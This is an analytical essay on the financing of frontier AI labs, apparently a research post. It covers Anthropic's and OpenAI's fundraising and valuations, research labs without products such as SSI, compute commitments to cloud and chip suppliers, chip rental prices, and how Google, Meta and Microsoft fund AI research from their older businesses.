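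OpenAI needs far more money than this round can supply. In a July presentation, it forecast that from 2026 to 2030 it would spend $278 billion more than it took in (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects to burn $45bn in cash this year, The Information reports*). Raising a full $20 billion would cover about 7 per cent of that shortfall. Borrowing is expensive for OpenAI because it has no credit rating from the major agencies. Two of its investors think it may have to list its shares at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless the mood about AI improves quickly.

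### Whether investors respond to sales or to better models

If investors respond only to sales, a lab's funding still depends on selling products, though investors' money arrives a little before the revenue does. If they respond to better models, a lab could keep raising money by making research progress that customers never see.

Anthropic's value has roughly followed its sales. In September 2025 investors valued it at about 33 times its annualized revenue (third-quarter revenue multiplied by four). By May 2026 its run-rate revenue was $47 billion, according to Quartz (2026), and investors valued it at about 21 times that. At the listing they valued it at about 22 times annualized third-quarter revenue. In the fourteen months from September 2025 to the listing, its sales grew twelvefold and its value eightfold.

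But Anthropic's models were improving too. It announced the May round the same day it launched Claude Opus 4.8. Better models bring in customers, so sales and capability usually rise together. A successful round at a fast-growing lab therefore doesn't show whether investors were paying for sales or capability.

When OpenAI sought funding in the autumn, it had just increased its quarterly sales by almost half, and its new models had impressed users. Both should have made investors keen, yet some reduced their commitments. The Next Web's *OpenAI cuts its funding round target to $20bn, FT reports* (2026) links this to a fall in AI shares. The Nasdaq index dropped 2.9 per cent on the day of OpenAI's deadline, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had lost 12 per cent the day before.

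*OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026), from the hedge-fund site HedgeCo, adds that investors were asking that week whether the big technology companies' spending on chips and data centres would earn an adequate return. Doubts about the whole industry's future sales therefore probably made it harder for OpenAI to raise money, even though its own sales were growing quickly. A lab's funding seems to depend partly on how investors see the industry, and a lab that raises money often can suffer from a bad month that has little to do with its own performance.

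OpenAI may also have asked too much. Its price was about 31 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, although it was losing far more money than Anthropic. At Anthropic's current trading ratio of about 21, OpenAI would be worth a little over $800 billion. Investors who paid the higher price were presumably counting on future growth, such as the forecast that revenue would triple in 2027 or the hope of earning more from ChatGPT's enormous free audience. One investor in both companies told the Financial Times that they "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another".

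In late October, Tully gave Anthropic an expected value of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. Three weeks later, the company sold shares in its listing at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. In between, it reported slower growth for the third quarter. The slowdown in sales may explain only part of the drop, because AI shares were also falling over those weeks.

Share prices are also too erratic for a single move to mean much. Anthropic's shares reached $114.99 on their first day of trading, then fell back to around $95 by early afternoon. The drop cut the company's value by about $360 billion within hours, more than all the outside money it has raised. One person quoted by CBS News partly attributed the volatility to "wildly different opinions" about how profitable Anthropic will be.

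### Labs with nothing to sell

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Ilya Sutskever's lab, raised its money without any sales. In September 2024 investors valued it at $5 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that five months later it was raising more than $1 billion at a valuation of over $30 billion and still had no revenue. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* later put the valuation at $32 billion and named Alphabet and Nvidia as backers.

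The valuation arithmetic helps to explain why investors would do this. Since $32 billion is 1.6 per cent of $2 trillion, the price would be fair to an investor who sees a 1.6 per cent chance that SSI will be worth $2 trillion and expects nothing otherwise. If SSI issued new shares along the way, the chance would have to be higher. A famous founder and a promising idea may be enough to convince somebody of a chance that small. At a valuation of $2 trillion, the same investor would have to be nearly certain of success, or see a fair chance of something far larger, and would want much better evidence.

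In an interview with Patel in November 2025, Sutskever said that SSI had raised $3 billion and that its research compute was "really not that small". He argued that other labs raise more, but they spend much of it on inference, need engineers and salespeople for their products, and devote much of their research to product features. After subtracting all of this, he said, the difference is a lot smaller. He added that a lab with a different approach doesn't need the largest possible scale to show that the approach works.

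Patel replied that OpenAI was spending an estimated $5–6 billion a year on experiments, not counting inference. At that rate, OpenAI would spend as much as SSI's entire funding in about six or seven months. Sutskever answered that larger labs divide their compute among many projects.

His earlier point, that a new approach can be proven at a smaller scale, is more convincing, and SSI's next deal is consistent with it. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia made what SSI called a "substantial" investment, which would let the lab increase its compute tenfold within a year. SSI announced that its research had become "worth scaling", according to The Next Web's *Nvidia just invested in a company that sells nothing* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026), cites press reports that put the investment at $5 billion, and notes that Nvidia agreed to the deal after closely examining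 SSI's secret research.

This is the best evidence that a lab can raise money on its research results without having any customers. But it is weaker than it looks because Nvidia, unlike an ordinary investor, will probably get some of its money back when SSI buys its chips.

SSI is small by frontier standards, even with Nvidia's money. *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Gilead, 2026) puts its total funding at $7 billion including Nvidia's share, while the data firm PitchBook counts $7 billion before Nvidia's investment, which would bring the total to about $12 billion.

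Several newer companies have raised money to pursue recursive self-improvement or related work. The Information lists Recursive Superintelligence, which wants to build a system as smart as "50,000 PhDs", and the smaller Inherent. The similarly named Ricursive makes AI tools for designing AI chips. Anthropic's research compute cost about $72 million a day in the third quarter of 2026 if research made up two-thirds of its compute bill, as it did in the first half of the year.

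| Money raised | Amount | Days of Anthropic's research compute |
|---|---|---|
| SSI, total up to November 2025 | $3 billion | 42 |
| SSI, Nvidia's reported investment | $5 billion | 70 |
| Recursive Superintelligence | $650 million | 9 |
| Ricursive | $300 million | 4 |
| Inherent | $50 million | less than 1 |

A small lab can spread its money over years, and one good idea might be worth more than many days of Anthropic's experiments. But if research needs compute on the frontier scale, Recursive Superintelligence's $650 million wouldn't last two weeks. These companies show that investors will put hundreds of millions or low billions of dollars into research with no product, but none of them has had to raise tens of billions a year that way.

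SSI may not stay out of the market either. When Patel asked how it would make money, Sutskever said that it was focusing on research for now and that the answer would "reveal itself". He said "maybe" when asked whether the plan was still to go straight to superintelligence without selling anything first.

The plan was attractive because a lab with no products can stay out of what he called the rat race, in which competition forces difficult trade-offs. But he gave two reasons the plan might change. One was that superintelligence could take a long time, in which case SSI would presumably need either revenue or much more patience from its investors. The other was that people need to see powerful AI in use, because reading about it is a poor substitute. He had come to think it more important to release AI early and in stages, though even under the original plan he would have released the final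 system gradually.

Gilead reported that by August 2026 some of SSI's investors were thought to be pressing for progress towards a product. One of them, Gavin Baker, said SSI intended to launch its first language model within days, but no public launch seems to have followed. The report of pressure is secondhand. If it's right, even some investors who bought into a lab with no plans to sell anything were growing impatient after two years.

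### Profits without wide adoption of AI

Investors might not need AI to spread, because they could be paying for a share of a lab's discoveries or of businesses that its AI runs. A lab that invented a drug could earn money from patients who had never used a chatbot. A lab whose agents ran a software company could take customers from existing firms without waiting for those firms to reorganise around AI.

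Price competition makes it more attractive for a lab to keep its model to itself and sell only the results, such as a new drug. Rivals can copy a model by training on the answers it gives to customers, as thomaaaskirk points out, but they learn much less about it from a finished drug. A lab that sold only results might therefore earn a higher margin than one that sold access to its model.

The chance of such profits doesn't have to be high, either. On the assumptions of the main example, a one-in-ten chance of earning $2.5 trillion a year would justify a value of $2 trillion, even if the company were worth nothing otherwise. An investor could believe in that one-in-ten chance and still think AI will probably spread slowly and earn little.

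Making $250 billion a year in profit from discoveries such as drugs would still require a very large number of buyers. Selling discoveries would avoid the delay of teaching organisations to use AI, but clinical trials, regulatory approval and building factories would still take time. For an investor who wants 12 per cent a year, the yearly profit needed doubles with about every six years of delay. If profits from discoveries took fifteen years to reach full size instead of ten, they would have to be $440 billion a year. AI-run software or trading businesses could start earning much sooner, but other labs with similar models would compete for the same profits.

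The objection is right that labs could repay investors without broad adoption of AI itself. But Anthropic and OpenAI raised the largest funding rounds on the strength of fast-growing model sales. SSI comes closest to raising money on the promise of future discoveries, and it has raised at most about a tenth of what Anthropic raised in November. Investors have no record of profits from AI-made discoveries that they could use to project $250 billion a year. A lab that earned even a few billion dollars a year from its own drugs or AI-run companies would give them such a record, much as Anthropic's early sales did for its models.

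## Cloud and chip companies as financiers of independent labs

Cloud and chip companies have a reason that other investors don't have to fund a lab, because the lab spends much of its money on what they sell. They buy shares in the lab, and they also build data centres for it long before revenue from its customers covers the cost.

### Amazon's deal with Anthropic

In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion more, tied to milestones, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic counted $5 billion from Amazon in its May funding round. *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) adds that Amazon agreed to supply up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity. Almazora (2026) reports in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* that Anthropic has to spend $110 billion with Amazon between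 May 2026 and April 2036.

Amazon then builds the data centres and fills them with chips. The contract counts towards its backlog, the orders it has signed but not yet delivered. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, points out that Anthropic pays the cloud companies only as they deliver capacity. Amazon books its share of these payments as revenue. It also still owns shares in Anthropic, and their value depends on how well Anthropic does.

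Suppose Anthropic spends all of Amazon's $5 billion investment on Amazon's compute, which costs Amazon $3 billion in chips and electricity to provide. Amazon has then in effect paid $3 billion for $5 billion of shares, a 40 per cent discount. That could make it willing to invest at a valuation that other investors would refuse. The discount disappears if Amazon could have rented the same chips to someone else at the same price, as it probably could when chips are scarce.

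That $5 billion is circular, since it leaves Amazon as an investment and returns as sales. This makes Amazon's revenue weaker evidence of outside demand than it appears. But the $5 billion is less than 5 per cent of what Anthropic has promised to pay, and even the full $25 billion would be only 23 per cent. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors, such as those who bought shares in its public offering. Anthropic can use the chips for research wherever the money came from.

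Suppliers provided at least $41 billion, or about a sixth, of the roughly $259 billion that Anthropic has raised. That counts $15 billion in May and $26 billion in November, but not whatever Microsoft and Nvidia put into the February round. In late 2025, Microsoft had promised up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, alongside a $30 billion contract for Microsoft's cloud.

Suppliers may spend much more on buildings and chips. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI infrastructure at about $50 billion. At that price, 5 gigawatts would cost Amazon $250 billion, more than twice Anthropic's minimum payments. Amazon's own chips are probably cheaper than Nvidia's, and Amazon may never build the full 5 gigawatts. If it does, it will need other tenants unless Anthropic buys far more than the minimum.

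The arrangement also concentrates Amazon's risk. If Anthropic failed, an ordinary shareholder would lose only the value of its shares in Anthropic, but Amazon would also lose a major customer and have to find new tenants for the data centres.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Most of Anthropic's largest contracts require it to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. Its prospectus says of the Google contract, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." The table gives the November amounts for the three cloud companies and otherwise follows the draft prospectus Reuters described in September.

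| Supplier | Amount | Period in the draft | Anthropic's way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google-designed chips) | $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | None; it pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Similar to Google |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Microsoft |
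| SpaceX | Up to $84.5 billion | Through 2029 | 90 days' notice for most of it |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | Not reported | Depends on price, financing and other terms |

Reported totals range from $518 billion to about $900 billion, mainly because they count different things. The lowest is the sum of the amounts in the draft for these six suppliers. The highest comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), which uses the amended prospectus of 10 November.

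| Reported total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $518 billion | Six suppliers in the draft prospectus |
| $630 billion | Seven service and leasing contracts in the October prospectus, as counted by Tully |
| Up to $750 billion | The draft's contracts, plus up to $86 billion with the smaller cloud companies Nscale and Lambda and up to $150 billion still under negotiation |
| About $800 billion | Parekh's tally of the October prospectus, supplier by supplier |
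| $900.9 billion | All purchase and lease obligations through 2045, most of them for compute |

Of the $518 billion, Anthropic has no right to cancel about 80 per cent, or about $414 billion. Tully puts the total at $630 billion and the share that Anthropic can't cancel at 70 per cent, or $441 billion. Tully's share is lower because the contracts Tully adds are mostly easier to cancel, but the amount that Anthropic must pay is higher.

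Some of the largest total, $900.9 billion, may never come due. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) finds that about $214 billion of it can be terminated or depends on conditions, such as whether the supplier can raise money or get permits. Half of the total comes due only after 2030.

### Renting Colossus from a rival

SpaceX had trouble connecting its Colossus 1 data centre to its other sites because of signal delays and mismatched chips, according to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. So it rented the data centre to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month instead of using it for its own model, Grok. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found the same price in SpaceX's prospectus, for capacity across two clusters until May 2029.

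A second agreement raises the rent to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, or $37 billion a year. That is almost as much as Anthropic's entire compute bill at its third-quarter rate. Either side can give 90 days' notice on the first agreement from January 2027 and on the second from March. SpaceX, a competitor, could therefore take back a large part of Anthropic's compute within a few months. But it would lose much of its revenue, since one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5 per cent of its third-quarter total.

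Anthropic pays a high price for this flexibility. According to *Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, a megawatt of capacity costs about $40 million a year under contracts of three to six months, but between $9.7 million and $18.7 million a year under five-year contracts. A five-year contract therefore costs about as much in total as 1.2 to 2.3 years at the short-term price. If a lab expects to need the chips for longer than that, and short-term prices hold, it saves money by accepting a contract that it can't cancel.

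### OpenAI's plan to 2030

OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, a presentation OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal put the figure at $856 billion. Some of the increase may come from a broader definition, because the July figure also covers "infrastructure". OpenAI's main partners include the cloud companies Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon and the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.

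OpenAI's forecast of its cash burn to 2030 fell from $305 billion to $278 billion while its compute plan grew. Stan attributes this to partners financing much of the construction. If a partner spends $50 billion on a site that opens at the start of 2029 and charges OpenAI $10 billion a year, OpenAI will have paid $20 billion by the end of 2030, and the partner will still have $30 billion to recover. The compute plan can include the full $50 billion, while OpenAI's cash burn over that period includes only the $20 billion in rent.

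Even if OpenAI spent all of the $278 billion on compute, it would cover only about a third of the $856 billion. Customers have to pay for the rest by 2030, or partners have to finance it for longer. OpenAI's forecast of $350 billion in revenue for 2030, about ten times this year's, suggests it expects most of the money to come from customers.

### Building first and finding customers later

Cloud and chip suppliers make labs less dependent on current sales by letting them use chips before revenue from customers has covered the cost. Anthropic has spent little on equipment of its own because suppliers have covered most of the construction cost. Suppliers may also be more patient than other creditors. A supplier that has built a site for one lab and owns shares in that lab may prefer accepting late payments to pushing the lab into bankruptcy.

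Anthropic is starting to take on more of the construction cost. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company plans to set up its own data centres. In some deals it will buy the chips and other equipment itself, which according to Tully make up around 80 per cent of a data centre's cost. Suppliers will then carry less of the risk, and Anthropic will need more cash upfront.

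The argument that suppliers tighten the funding link is based on what a lab owes after it signs a compute contract. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's payments are fixed, while its customers can leave at any time. Many of its largest customers have no long-term contract, and two customers provided nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue. Dario Amodei responds to this risk by ordering compute for a slow-revenue-growth scenario near the bottom tenth of what Anthropic thinks possible.

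Even so, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow a lot to cover the contracts. The payments due from October 2027 to the end of 2030 average about $117 billion a year, based on EconoTimes' figures. If Anthropic kept spending 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, as it did in the third quarter, it would need about $200 billion of revenue a year, three times its recent rate.

Both arguments are right, but at different times. Before a lab signs a contract, a supplier's willingness to build means that the lab's current sales don't limit its growth. Once the payments start, the lab needs more customers than if it had grown more slowly. Anthropic's savings would delay this problem for two or three years.

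### When suppliers become cautious

In late November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis told clients that the rental market for Nvidia's chips was cooling. SpaceX had cut the rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to $10–12. TMTPost's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%* adds that Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, which SpaceX was now offering for around $5 an hour, 23 per cent below the market price. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply".

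This is still weak evidence of a glut. An index of actual rental deals, which Parekh cites, shows prices between 9 and 24 per cent below their autumn peaks, depending on the chip, but the rent for Blackwell B200s was still 48 per cent higher than in late August. Anthropic may have returned the H200s because cheaper long-term capacity was arriving, as it says in its prospectus that it intends to replace short-term compute with such capacity. But JPMorgan expects shipments of AI chips to rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

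Falling rents could make lenders more cautious about new data centres. Elon Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost closed to companies with little revenue apart from AI data centres. Musk has an interest in saying this, because he runs SpaceX, which competes with those companies. But Anthropic also warns in its amended prospectus that suppliers may deliver late, or not at all, if they can't borrow. For example, $34.9 billion of Lambda's contract with Anthropic will end if Lambda doesn't secure a lease on its site.

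A credit squeeze would have little effect on Anthropic's compute in the next year, because only $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion due by September 2027 is conditional or can be terminated. The damage would come later, when Anthropic is counting on new sites to keep its compute growing.

Cheap chips would help small research labs most. At $5 an hour each, renting all 50,000 of the returned H200s would cost about $2.2 billion a year. An H200 has about as much computing power as an H100, so the cluster would have about 4 per cent of the computing power Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Safe Superintelligence could rent it for more than two years with the $5 billion that Nvidia reportedly invested, without selling anything.

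The largest labs would gain much less. Short-term rents would have to fall by more than half to undercut their five-year contracts. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter. Paying a quarter less for it would have saved Anthropic 13 per cent of its compute bill, enough for about five weeks of growth at its recent pace. SpaceX's price cut may not have saved Anthropic anything, because it only lowered small renters' prices to roughly what Anthropic and Google were already paying.

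The type of chip cluster also matters. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports that Musk responded to stories about price cuts by saying that deployments of up to about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper, while some large, tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. If so, a lab could run small experiments for less money but would save nothing on its largest training runs. Most research compute goes to experiments, so those savings could still help, unless the useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the final run.

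The effect on labs also depends on why the chips are idle. If suppliers built too many, labs with growing sales could rent more for the same money. If customers stopped buying AI, chips would be cheapest when labs had the least revenue to rent them. A rich supplier might then accept a lab's shares in place of rent, because an idle chip earns nothing. Smaller cloud companies couldn't easily do that, since they need cash to repay their own lenders.

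## Research paid for by advertising and cloud profits at Google, Meta and Microsoft

A large technology company can pay for its AI lab's chips with money from businesses that were profitable long before ChatGPT, so the lab doesn't have to persuade a supplier or an outside investor to fund them. Meta is the clearest case because nearly all of its revenue comes from advertising. Google and Microsoft also rent out computing power, so part of their profit already comes from AI.

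### What the three companies earn and spend

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus what it spends on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. In the third quarter of 2026 it was negative at both Google's parent, Alphabet (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*), and Meta (杨, 2026, *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*). Microsoft's was still positive, according to *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, AlphaSense's summary of the company's call with analysts.

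| July to September 2026 | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating profit | $40.6 billion | $13.0 billion | $45.9 billion |
| Cash from operations | $42.3 billion | $32.8 billion | $58 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $51.4 billion | $34.9 billion | $45.2 billion |
| Free cash flow | −$9.1 billion | −$2.1 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Capital expenditure planned for 2026 | $195–205 billion | $135–145 billion | about $170 billion |

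(Microsoft's capital expenditure includes leases, which its free cash flow doesn't subtract.)

The profits come from very different businesses. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives the Google Cloud figure below, and Lounge Toritaro's *Alphabet（GOOGL）2026年Q3決算【3階建て米国株シリーズ第5回決算】* (2026) gives the loss on Alphabet's experimental companies. Microsoft's profit split is derived from the profit margin on its consumer business.

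| Business | Operating profit, July to September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Google's search, YouTube and other services | $39.2 billion |
| Google Cloud | $11.1 billion |
| Alphabet's experimental companies, such as Waymo | −$2.1 billion |
| Alphabet's shared costs | −$7.7 billion |
| Meta's apps, such as Facebook and Instagram | $17.1 billion |
| Meta's virtual-reality and smart-glasses division, Reality Labs | −$4.1 billion |
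| Microsoft's cloud, Office and AI agents | about $40.5 billion |
| Microsoft's devices and consumer products | about $5.4 billion |

Alphabet's shared costs, which include developing its general AI models and corporate overheads, were smaller than Anthropic's compute bill of $9.9 billion for the same quarter. Google's advertising and other services earned enough to cover these shared costs five times over.

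Meta's profit was unusually low because of a $9.9 billion charge for a settlement with American states. Without that charge, the apps would have earned about $27 billion.

### How much research the older businesses could fund

If AI products earned nothing, each company could still spend roughly the after-tax profit from its older businesses on AI research every year without borrowing. That profit already allows for wear on existing equipment, so a company that spent all of it could still replace its old servers.

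For Alphabet, the calculation includes Google's services but not its cloud business. For Meta, it includes the apps before the settlement charge. Microsoft doesn't publish a profit for Azure, its cloud-computing business, but *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) gives Azure's revenue as $33.2 billion. If Azure earned the same 53 per cent margin as the division it belongs to, the rest of Microsoft earned about $28 billion in the quarter.

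| Company | Yearly profit without AI or cloud rental | After 20 per cent tax | Multiple of Anthropic's research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $157 billion | $125 billion | 4.8 |
| Meta | $108 billion | $86 billion | 3.3 |
| Microsoft | $113 billion | $91 billion | 3.5 |

In the last column, Anthropic's research compute is $26 billion a year. Any of Google, Meta and Microsoft could therefore fund much more research than Anthropic does now, without AI customers or new investors.

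The figures are probably too low for Alphabet and Meta, because their profits are calculated after subtracting some spending on AI staff and chips. Microsoft's could be too high or too low. Azure probably earns a lower margin than Office, which would leave more profit in the rest of the company, but the rest also includes sales of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

None of the three could pay for its present building plans from the profits of its older businesses. Alphabet's capital expenditure for 2026 is at least $70 billion more than its older businesses earn after tax. It has also made $1.08 trillion of commitments that run past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*), or $180 billion a year if spread over six years. So if AI earned nothing, Alphabet could afford a huge research programme but would struggle to pay for all the data centres it has ordered.

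Alphabet is still much less exposed than Anthropic. Its commitments equal about two years of its revenue, while Anthropic's $900 billion in commitments equals about thirteen years of Anthropic's revenue.

### Google's advertising, cloud and chips

Alphabet's spending rose from $24 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $51 billion a year later. Its free cash flow was already −$5.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The next quarter, it borrowed $28.7 billion by selling notes, raised $12.4 billion by selling shares, and bought back no stock.

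Part of the cash shortfall was temporary. Unpaid customer bills, unsold inventory and similar items tied up $17.4 billion of cash in the quarter, and without them free cash flow would have been about $8 billion. But Alphabet has to spend another $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan, which would probably make free cash flow negative even if those items tied up no more cash.

Whether this spending counts as a subsidy depends on what the chips are used for. Customers are renting many of the new ones, and Google also sells complete systems built around its own AI chips, called TPUs. Spending on these chips is an ordinary investment in a fast-growing business. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion and its operating profit tripled. Its backlog of signed orders was already $240 billion at the end of 2025, which Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* attributes to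 demand for AI products.

Cloud computing is also a way of selling AI. Some of Google Cloud's largest customers are AI labs, including Anthropic, which pay for their chips with money from their own customers and investors. Cloud profits would fall if AI sold badly, so only advertising profits are a fair test of whether AI research depends on selling AI.

The evidence that AI improves advertising is weaker at Google. Sundar Pichai, who runs Alphabet, said its AI investments were increasing searches, which were growing at their fastest rate in five years. Yet growth in search revenue slowed from 17 per cent in the second quarter to 12 per cent in the third. People clicked on 8 per cent more ads than a year before, and each click cost advertisers 4 per cent more. AI could still be protecting Google from losing searches to chatbots.

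### Meta, the cleanest test

Advertising provided $63.1 billion of Meta's $64.6 billion in revenue in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Meta has no cloud business on Google's scale, so almost none of the money for its chips comes from selling AI.

Advertising and cloud profits have paid for research compute on the scale of the leading independent labs. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's lab had nearly as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. Meta's lab launched Muse Wonder, which Meta (2026) calls its first frontier model, in 2026. Meta therefore had a very large computing budget before it had a model it considered competitive, let alone one with paying customers.

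Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, told shareholders that "our investments are paying off". Advertising revenue grew because Meta showed 10 per cent more ads than a year earlier and charged 14 per cent more per ad on average. Meta credits AI with improving its recommendations and ad targeting.

If Meta spends $140 billion on equipment that lasts five years and wants a 12 per cent yearly return, it needs about $39 billion of extra profit in each of those years. Its advertising revenue is growing by about $52 billion a year. If nearly all of that growth were profit, AI would have to generate roughly three-quarters of it to justify one year of spending. The next year's spending would require a further increase in profit.

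So AI could be earning back a good part of its cost, though probably not all of it. But much of this benefit may come from specialised systems that choose posts and ads, which Meta could improve without trying to build superintelligence. There is less evidence of a benefit from its frontier models. EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026) describes lower costs for processing content with Muse models, but only in offline tests, which don't involve live users.

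Meta is also willing to fund research that loses money, as it does at Reality Labs. The division has lost more than $10 billion a year since 2021, and its revenue in the third quarter was only $443 million. Meta expects it to lose $18–19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027. This year's loss is about 70 per cent of Anthropic's recent annual rate of spending on research compute.

### Microsoft's choice to stay behind

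Microsoft can afford frontier research more comfortably than Google or Meta. It expects free cash flow to stay positive through the financial year ending June 2027 (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). It returned $10.2 billion to shareholders in the latest quarter and hadn't yet used the debt markets to fund its AI spending.

Microsoft has the money for frontier research, but it aims to build models that come within three to six months of the leading ones, at a fraction of the training cost. It can do this partly because it has access to other labs' work. As of late 2025, it owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI's for-profit company and had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property through 2032, according to Neowin's *Microsoft posts $27.7 billion profit in Q1 FY2026*.

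In July 2026 Microsoft told investors that one of its own AI models had cut chip costs by 89 per cent in Dynamics 365, its business software, and that another had cut them by up to 84 per cent in PowerPoint. Research on such models can pay for itself without a separate AI product, as long as many people use the existing software.

Most of Microsoft's AI spending serves paying customers. In April, Microsoft said its AI business had annual revenue of more than $37 billion, up 123 per cent. Azure's revenue grew 48 per cent in the latest quarter, and the company's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply.

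That demand makes Microsoft's own research more expensive. When customers want every available chip, Microsoft gives up rental income on each one it keeps for research. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, accepted that cost in October 2025. According to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*, he said Microsoft sometimes refused cloud business that was too concentrated, and that "we have to fund our own R&D and model capability".

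Google faces the same trade-off. For companies that own a cloud, poor AI sales can therefore help research in the short term by freeing up chips that customers no longer want, but over several years they would discourage these companies from buying new chips.

### How shareholders reacted

Shareholders have been more tolerant when they could see revenue from the spending. On 29 October 2025 Alphabet raised its forecast for capital expenditure, and its shares still rose as much as 7.5 per cent after hours, according to Infinity Compliance's *Google Cloud, Gemini power Alphabet earnings as ‘AI now driving real business’*. Bloomberg's *Alphabet Rises on Sales Beat Fueled by Google Cloud Unit Growth* (2025) attributes the rise to strong demand for cloud and AI services. Meta also announced higher spending that day, without a large cloud business to show for it, and its shares fell about 11 per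 cent the next day. (A large one-off tax charge complicates the comparison.)

A year later Alphabet lost some of that goodwill when its shares fell 9.8 per cent to $293.09 in after-hours trading on 28 October 2026, according to 东方财富网's *谷歌Q3营收1276亿美元 AI烧钱更猛了 现金流亮红灯* (2026). That cut the company's value by about $390 billion, nearly twice its planned capital expenditure for the year. Revenue, adjusted profit and free cash flow had all missed forecasts, so higher spending was only one cause of the fall. Meta's shares had also fallen the week before, when it reported negative free cash flow.

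Microsoft's shares rose by up to 4 per cent on the same evening that Alphabet's fell. Azure had grown faster than analysts expected, and Microsoft had spent less than they expected because some suppliers delivered capacity late.

A lower share price doesn't take money away from a company that funds research out of its profits. It would matter little even to Alphabet, which is now selling shares. The $12.4 billion Alphabet raised in the third quarter is about 0.3 per cent of its value, so if the price fell by 10 per cent, it would need to sell only slightly more of the company to raise the same amount. Shareholders exert pressure mainly through their power to replace the people in charge.

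### Founders with most of the votes

At Meta and Alphabet, other shareholders can't outvote the founders. The founders hold special shares with ten votes each, while ordinary voting shares carry one. Founders who own all the special shares can win any vote with just over an eleventh of the voting shares. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60 per cent of Meta's votes, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control just over half of Alphabet's. Microsoft has no comparable arrangement, and it is the only one of the three with positive free cash flow. Three companies are too few to prove that founder control explains the difference in cash flow.

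Zuckerberg has given way to shareholders before, though he could have ignored them. On 27 October 2022 Meta's shares lost almost a quarter of their value after the company announced more spending on data centres and virtual reality. Two weeks later it cut 11,000 jobs, and it then reduced its planned capital expenditure for 2023. A falling share price costs founders more money than anyone else and makes it harder to keep staff who are paid partly in shares.

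Reality Labs lost more in 2023 than in 2022, even as the rest of Meta cut costs. Zuckerberg's control of the company seems to have protected the project he cared about most. If frontier AI is now that project, a fall in Meta's share price might slow its data-centre building without doing much harm to its research.

### Rockets and a hedge fund

Elon Musk's xAI also has a parent company with other income. SpaceX, which Musk controls, acquired xAI in February 2026 and earns money from rocket launches and its Starlink satellite internet service. SpaceX can therefore fund the lab with Starlink subscriptions and with money from investors who may have bought shares in its June listing mainly for its rocket business.

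But SpaceX rents many of its chips to Anthropic instead of using them for its own models. If it took that capacity back for xAI, it would give up about $37 billion a year in rent at full delivery, more than Anthropic now spends on research compute. Even a funder with a strong personal interest in AI may therefore prefer to rent out its chips.

DeepSeek, the Chinese lab that became famous in January 2025 for its R1 model, began with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund co-founded by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. High-Flyer used machine learning to trade shares and had bought thousands of AI chips before DeepSeek existed. In 2024 Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the lab's problem was the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China, and that money had never been a problem.

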